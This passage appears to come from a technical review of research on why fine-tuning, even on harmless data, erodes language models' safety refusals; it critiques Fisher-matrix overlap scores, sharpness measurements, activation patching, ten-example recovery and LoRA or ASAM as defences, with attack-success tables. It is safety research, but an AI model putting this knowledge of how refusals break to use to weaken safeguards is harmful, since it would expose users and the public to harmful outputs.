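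A defence that removes the sensitive part of the gradient only once, before training starts, would have nothing to remove in the example. Springer and colleagues add that the sensitive directions can rotate during training, so a defence would have to keep recalculating them.

The published proof has a gap. The damage formula is an approximation whose error can be as large as the cube of the distance the weights move. That distance is proportional to t, so the proof subtracts an error of order t³ from damage of order t⁴. For small t, the error can be larger than the damage. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. A more careful proof might remove the t³ term if the model starts out perfectly safe, because this measure of damage can't be negative. But other terms of order t⁴ would remain, and they could partly cancel the one in the law.

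If the start is only approximately safe, the bound also gives no information at first, because the bending hasn't yet exceeded the gradient's small sensitive component.

The law is therefore better read as a plausible mechanism than as proof that fine-tuning must break refusals. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Springer, later described the result in similarly limited terms, as a set of conditions sufficient for a "quartic onset" of damage. (One index of papers lists their abstract under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, which appears to belong to different work.)

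### What the overlap score predicted

Springer and colleagues didn't test the fourth-power law itself. A test would require saving the model at several early points in training and checking whether damage rises about 16-fold each time the training time doubles, but they measured harm only at the end of each run. They also didn't measure the bending, because the calculation takes too much compute for models of this size.

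*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports related measurements in a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, which has 70 million weights. It separates the effects of slope and curvature while further training on pretraining data reverses the model's fine-tuning. The curvature term mattered more when the fine-tuning mix had contained less pretraining data.

Springer and colleagues did examine concentration in their experiments. They took gradients from 100 safe responses in the BeaverTails dataset, randomly compressed each to 4,096 numbers, and calculated a Fisher matrix for each of several individual weight matrices. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 would be zero for any skill. Only the fast decline among the 100 largest is evidence of concentration.

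They then asked whether movement in the sensitive directions predicts harm. Write Δw for a fine-tuning update, flattened into one long vector and compressed in the same way. Their overlap score is

overlap = Δwᵀ F Δw

which is twice the damage predicted by the quadratic formula. They fine-tuned two models on seven datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table shows the average grades, where higher means more harmful.

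| Training data | Full, Qwen3-1.7B | Full, LLaMA-3.2-3B | LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA, LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School maths, 100 examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
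| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the overlap score was much lower for the ordinary datasets than for the harmful answers and the two sets of bad advice. The exception was the selected Alpaca examples, which earlier researchers had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. A geometric warning would be most useful for examples like these, because a developer could recognise risky financial advice by reading it but might see nothing wrong with the Alpaca examples.

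With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, or that predicting its effects requires the second-order calculation, which was too computationally demanding for them to run. They tested neither explanation. The result weakens the case for using overlap with the refusal Fisher matrix to decide which updates to delete when pruning an adapter.

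Two of the LoRA runs also contradict the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. LLaMA scored 1.10 after training on dialogue summaries and 1.10 after school maths, compared with 1.11 before. The same LoRA settings raised the score to 4.89 with 100 harmful answers, so too little training doesn't explain the result. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a model's refusals or leave them intact, depending on the training data.

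The practical value of the score is also unclear. Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk before deployment, using only the training data and the Fisher matrix. But the formula needs Δw, which exists only after training, when a developer could test the model on harmful requests. The score quadruples when an update doubles in length, and Springer and colleagues don't compare it with length alone. That comparison would show whether the update's direction adds anything to the prediction.

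### A flatter loss that didn't protect refusals

Guo and colleagues gave two chat models extra safety training, on either 256 examples (Align-256) or about 10,000 (Align-10k). Each Align-10k example paired a harmful request with a refusal written by GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, training all the weights for five passes. GPT-4o mini judged the models' answers to HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests from Qi and colleagues. The table shows attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy on MMLU, averaged over two training runs.

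| Model | Version | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original chat model | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Align-256 | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Align-10k | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original chat model | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Align-256 | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Align-10k | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

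Extra safety training brought the attack success rate (ASR) to zero but gave little protection against later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, Llama Align-256 was less safe than the original chat model. The result doesn't depend on training with example refusals, because the ASR of a Llama model aligned with DPO also rose from 0% to 67.0%.

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which fits Qwen better than Llama. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and Llama lost between a third and two fifths of its margin over guessing. Qwen lost only three to five points on MMLU while its ASR rose by at least 56 points, so Qwen's results are the stronger evidence that refusals are unusually fragile.

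To measure sharpness, the researchers calculated a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix and took its largest eigenvalue. They did this on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and, as a comparison for ordinary knowledge, on 100 questions from SciQ, a science quiz. Safety training lowered the refusal sharpness about 100-fold through most layers. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples, it fell further in the middle layers but rose near the output. It rose 11.2-fold in the final layer's down-projection, the last matrix in the feed-forward part. In a model trained on SciQ, the same matrix's sharpness on SciQ questions rose only 1.2-fold.

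They conclude that this renewed sharpness disrupts "routing", the step in which the model turns its internal recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. But sharpness alone can't make a model unsafe, because the original chat model had a much sharper refusal loss than Align-10k through most layers and its ASR was only 6.2%. If safety training had flattened the loss in the final layer by the same factor of 100, an 11.2-fold rise in sharpness would still have left it about nine times flatter than in the original.

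An experiment with selected training examples offers some support for Springer and colleagues' idea that a safe start isn't enough. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. ASR still rose above 50% in every Llama version after training on them. Compared with training on random examples, ASR was 9 to 29 points lower with one method. With the other, it was lower for two versions but higher for Align-10k, at 70.6% against 63.4%. However, neither method involved checking whether the gradients avoided the sensitive directions of the Fisher matrix, so this isn't a direct test of the bending.

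### Patching the final layer

Guo and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned Llama model harmful requests and applied its output layer to its internal state after each layer, to see which words it would favour if it stopped there. The scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and later layers, as they had before fine-tuning, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and higher. This resembles Hahm and colleagues' probe result, in which an agent still represented the harm in a request but didn't act on it.

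To test for causes, the researchers used activation patching:

1. They gave the same harmful request to the aligned model and the fine-tuned one.
2. At the position where the response begins, they replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state after one layer with the aligned model's state.
3. They let the remaining layers run and measured the refusal margin, which is the highest score of any refusal word minus the highest score of any compliant word.

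Patching the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the difference in refusal margin. Patching in the other direction made the aligned model favour compliance. Guo and colleagues take both results as evidence that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

This result is almost guaranteed, though, because only a normalisation step and the conversion to word scores follow the final layer. Replacing the state there replaces nearly everything that determines the next word, including whatever earlier layers contributed. If the two models shared output weights, the patch would restore exactly 100%, wherever the damage had occurred. The smaller effects in earlier layers don't show where the damage occurred either, because later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's states at all the earlier positions in the prompt.

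A better test would swap weights instead of activations. Restoring only the final down-projection to its pre-fine-tuning values would show how much of the collapse comes from that matrix. This would be a form of adapter pruning that selects the matrix to prune using a measurement on refusals rather than the shape of the update.

### Recovery with ten examples

Refusals came back with very little training. Ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did the same in models fine-tuned on 5,000. Without any change to the weights, starting the response with a fixed prefix such as "I'm sorry" lowered ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% for Llama Align-256 and from 59.6% to 2.1% for Align-10k.

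Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning had left the model's knowledge of what to refuse mostly intact. The prefix results give this some support, because the same words worked much better in the model with more safety training. Bach and colleagues likewise base their repair method on loss geometry that a model keeps after fine-tuning.

But fast recovery could also mean that refusing is easy to learn from scratch. Giving the same ten examples to a pretrained model with no safety training would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a model that refused everything would reach 0% ASR too. Guo and colleagues report general benchmarks after recovery but no such test. Most scores held up, although Align-10k lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, when it recovered from full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples.

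### LoRA and ASAM as protection

If rising sharpness causes the collapse, limiting it during fine-tuning should help. Guo and colleagues tried to do this with ASAM and with LoRA. The table shows the results for Llama Align-10k, which started with an ASR of 0% and an MMLU score of 63.1%.

| Method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
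| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

LoRA gave the lowest attack success rate for both models, in all three versions and at both amounts of data. It also preserved general ability much better, while ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left Llama's MMLU score close to the level of random guessing.

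The paper concludes that both methods protect less as the data grows. That is true for LoRA on this model, where its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 48.6 to 36.4 points. ASAM's advantage didn't shrink here, at 17.5 points after 100 examples and 18.2 after 5,000. It did fall sharply on the original Qwen chat model, where ASAM lowered ASR from 63.6% to 32.7% after 100 examples but gave a slightly higher rate than ordinary fine-tuning after 5,000.

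The methods also ran with different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate flatness or low rank:

| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Updates for 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 20 | 25 |
| ASAM | 0.00005 | 10 | 50 |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 32 | About 20 |

Training settings such as batch size and learning rate can change safety on their own. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca for one pass at a learning rate of 0.00005, 46.4% of answers received the worst harmfulness grade with a batch size of 16, compared with 31.5% with a batch size of 64. At the smaller batch size, lowering the learning rate to 0.00002 cut the share to 23.6%. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also reports that harmfulness tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20. Ordinary fine-tuning and ASAM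 both used batch sizes in that range, while LoRA used a larger one.

These differences could explain part of LoRA's large advantage, but probably not all of it. LoRA used a higher learning rate, but the rates aren't directly comparable because LoRA trains different parameters. A fairer comparison would stop training each model once it reached the same performance on the new task.

Guo and colleagues attribute the protection to lower sharpness near the output, but they don't report sharpness for the models trained with LoRA or ASAM. In this experiment, ASAM flattens the loss on Alpaca, so it doesn't act directly on refusals. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* gives a reason for caution about related methods. Vaccine, a defence that trains a model to tolerate changes in its internal representations, reached an ASR of 99% in one experiment with harmless data. According to the paper, without harmful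 examples these changes follow the gradient of the task loss and push the representations toward harmful behaviour.

LoRA also gives no general protection against harmful data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model with LoRA on only ten harmful examples rapidly weakened the internal structure behind refusals and raised ASR.

Using the Fisher matrix for refusals directly may work better than flattening the task loss. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) tested this on guard models, which check for harmful content in systems such as agent pipelines. Harmless fine-tuning had destroyed the safety behaviour of one guard model, Granite Guardian. Fisher weighting, combined with a penalty that adapts during training, brought its refusal rate back to 75%. The result fits Springer and colleagues' advice to account for curvature, although a guard model's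 task is narrower than an agent's.

### Confidence can look like flatness

The 100-fold flattening that Guo and colleagues measured may partly reflect how confident the model was in its refusals. If p is the probability that the model refuses rather than complies, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's score is again p(1 − p), so the loss appears flatter as the model becomes more certain.

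This effect is well known in image classifiers. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) derives an exact formula for the total curvature of a final layer. The formula multiplies the sum of p(1 − p) over all classes by the squared length of the layer's average input. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that, with the usual classification loss, sharpness often drops late in training as accuracy approaches 100%.

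The loss can become flatter without the model changing any of its choices. Suppose a model scores refusing 2 points higher than complying. Its probability of refusing is then 0.88, and the curvature is 0.105. Doubling both scores raises the probability to 0.98 and lowers the curvature to 0.018, but the model preferred refusing before and still does. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argues for this reason that networks with low loss and large weights should look flat, whether or not they generalise well.

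Guo and colleagues estimated curvature in a way that makes the problem worse. They used an "empirical" Fisher matrix, which takes gradients only for fixed responses, in this case refusals, while the true Fisher matrix requires responses drawn from the model. In the two-choice example, the gradient for a refusal is 1 − p, so the empirical value is (1 − p)².

| Probability of refusing | True Fisher, p(1 − p) | Empirical Fisher, (1 − p)² |
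|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.95 lowers the empirical value 100-fold. The actual refusals contain many words, so the value depends on the probability of their exact wording. Guo and colleagues took their 100 test requests from the Align-10k training set, which the aligned model had already trained on for five passes. The model should therefore have assigned high probability to those refusals, so the loss would look flat on them even if it were much sharper on new requests.

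The same effect could produce some of the renewed sharpness. In the example, lowering the probability of refusing from 0.99 to 0.967 raises the empirical value about 11-fold. A drop in confidence after fine-tuning would therefore appear as a rise in sharpness, even if it were only a symptom of the collapse. But lower confidence at the output should tend to increase the gradients in every layer, so it doesn't easily explain why the middle layers became flatter at the same time. Something about the final layers may have changed as well.

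*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the empirical Fisher matrix doesn't generally capture curvature, and that the conditions under which it would are unlikely to hold in practice. Springer and colleagues define the true Fisher matrix in their theory but use the empirical one in their experiments, so this warning applies to both studies. Sampling the model's own responses to requests it hasn't trained on would give a better measurement, though even the true Fisher matrix shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

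Finding that the loss is flat at one point also gives little information about its shape further away. If fine-tuning moves the two-choice model's score enough to lower p from 0.99 to 0.5, the quadratic formula predicts damage of 0.10. The actual damage, measured as lost log-probability averaged over the original model's choices, is 0.64. The loss gets steeper as the model becomes less certain, so a confident model can lose its refusals quickly even if its loss starts out flat.

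### Few directions, but sharp compared with what?

Both studies found that the curvature for refusals is concentrated in a few directions. In the original Llama model, Guo and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue averaged 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% for SciQ. Wei and colleagues found something similar, that under 3% of weights support most refusals, though a few weights aren't the same as a few directions.

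Some of this concentration may come from the wording of the responses. Refusals often begin with nearly the same words, so their gradients may be similar, whereas answers to science questions vary. A fairer comparison would use a harmless task whose answers are as repetitive as refusals.

Even if safety is concentrated in a few directions, those directions may also support useful abilities. Ponkshe et al. (2026, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*) tested five Llama and Qwen models and found that the directions that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour. Blocking changes in those directions to protect refusals could therefore interfere with learning the new task.

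The two studies disagree about sharpness partly because they use the word differently. Springer and colleagues show that a few eigenvalues are large compared with the others in the same model. Guo and colleagues compare the largest eigenvalue before and after safety training. Eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1 are as concentrated as 1, 0.01 and 0.01, even though the second set is 100 times flatter. The same few directions could therefore dominate in both models.

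A conflict remains over how much the size of the curvature matters. Under the quadratic formula, the same movement should do 100 times less damage where the loss is 100 times flatter. Yet ASR rose almost as much in Llama Align-10k (60 points) as in the original chat model (69 points). Either fine-tuning moved Align-10k further in the sensitive directions, or curvature measured at the start poorly predicted damage over the whole path. The confidence effect makes the second explanation plausible.

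The same problem could affect curvature-based pruning, even when the loss includes refusals. In the earlier example with invented curvatures, a rule that added the estimated increases in text loss and refusal loss deleted weight A and kept weight B. If the model were so confident in its refusals that their measured curvature was 100 times lower, the estimated increases in refusal loss would fall to 0.0001 for A and 0.05 for B, and the totals would fall to 0.5001 and 0.175. The rule would then delete B, the weight that refusals depend on most. Multiplying the refusal loss by 100 would correct this example, but a developer wouldn't know the right factor without testing the pruned model's refusals.
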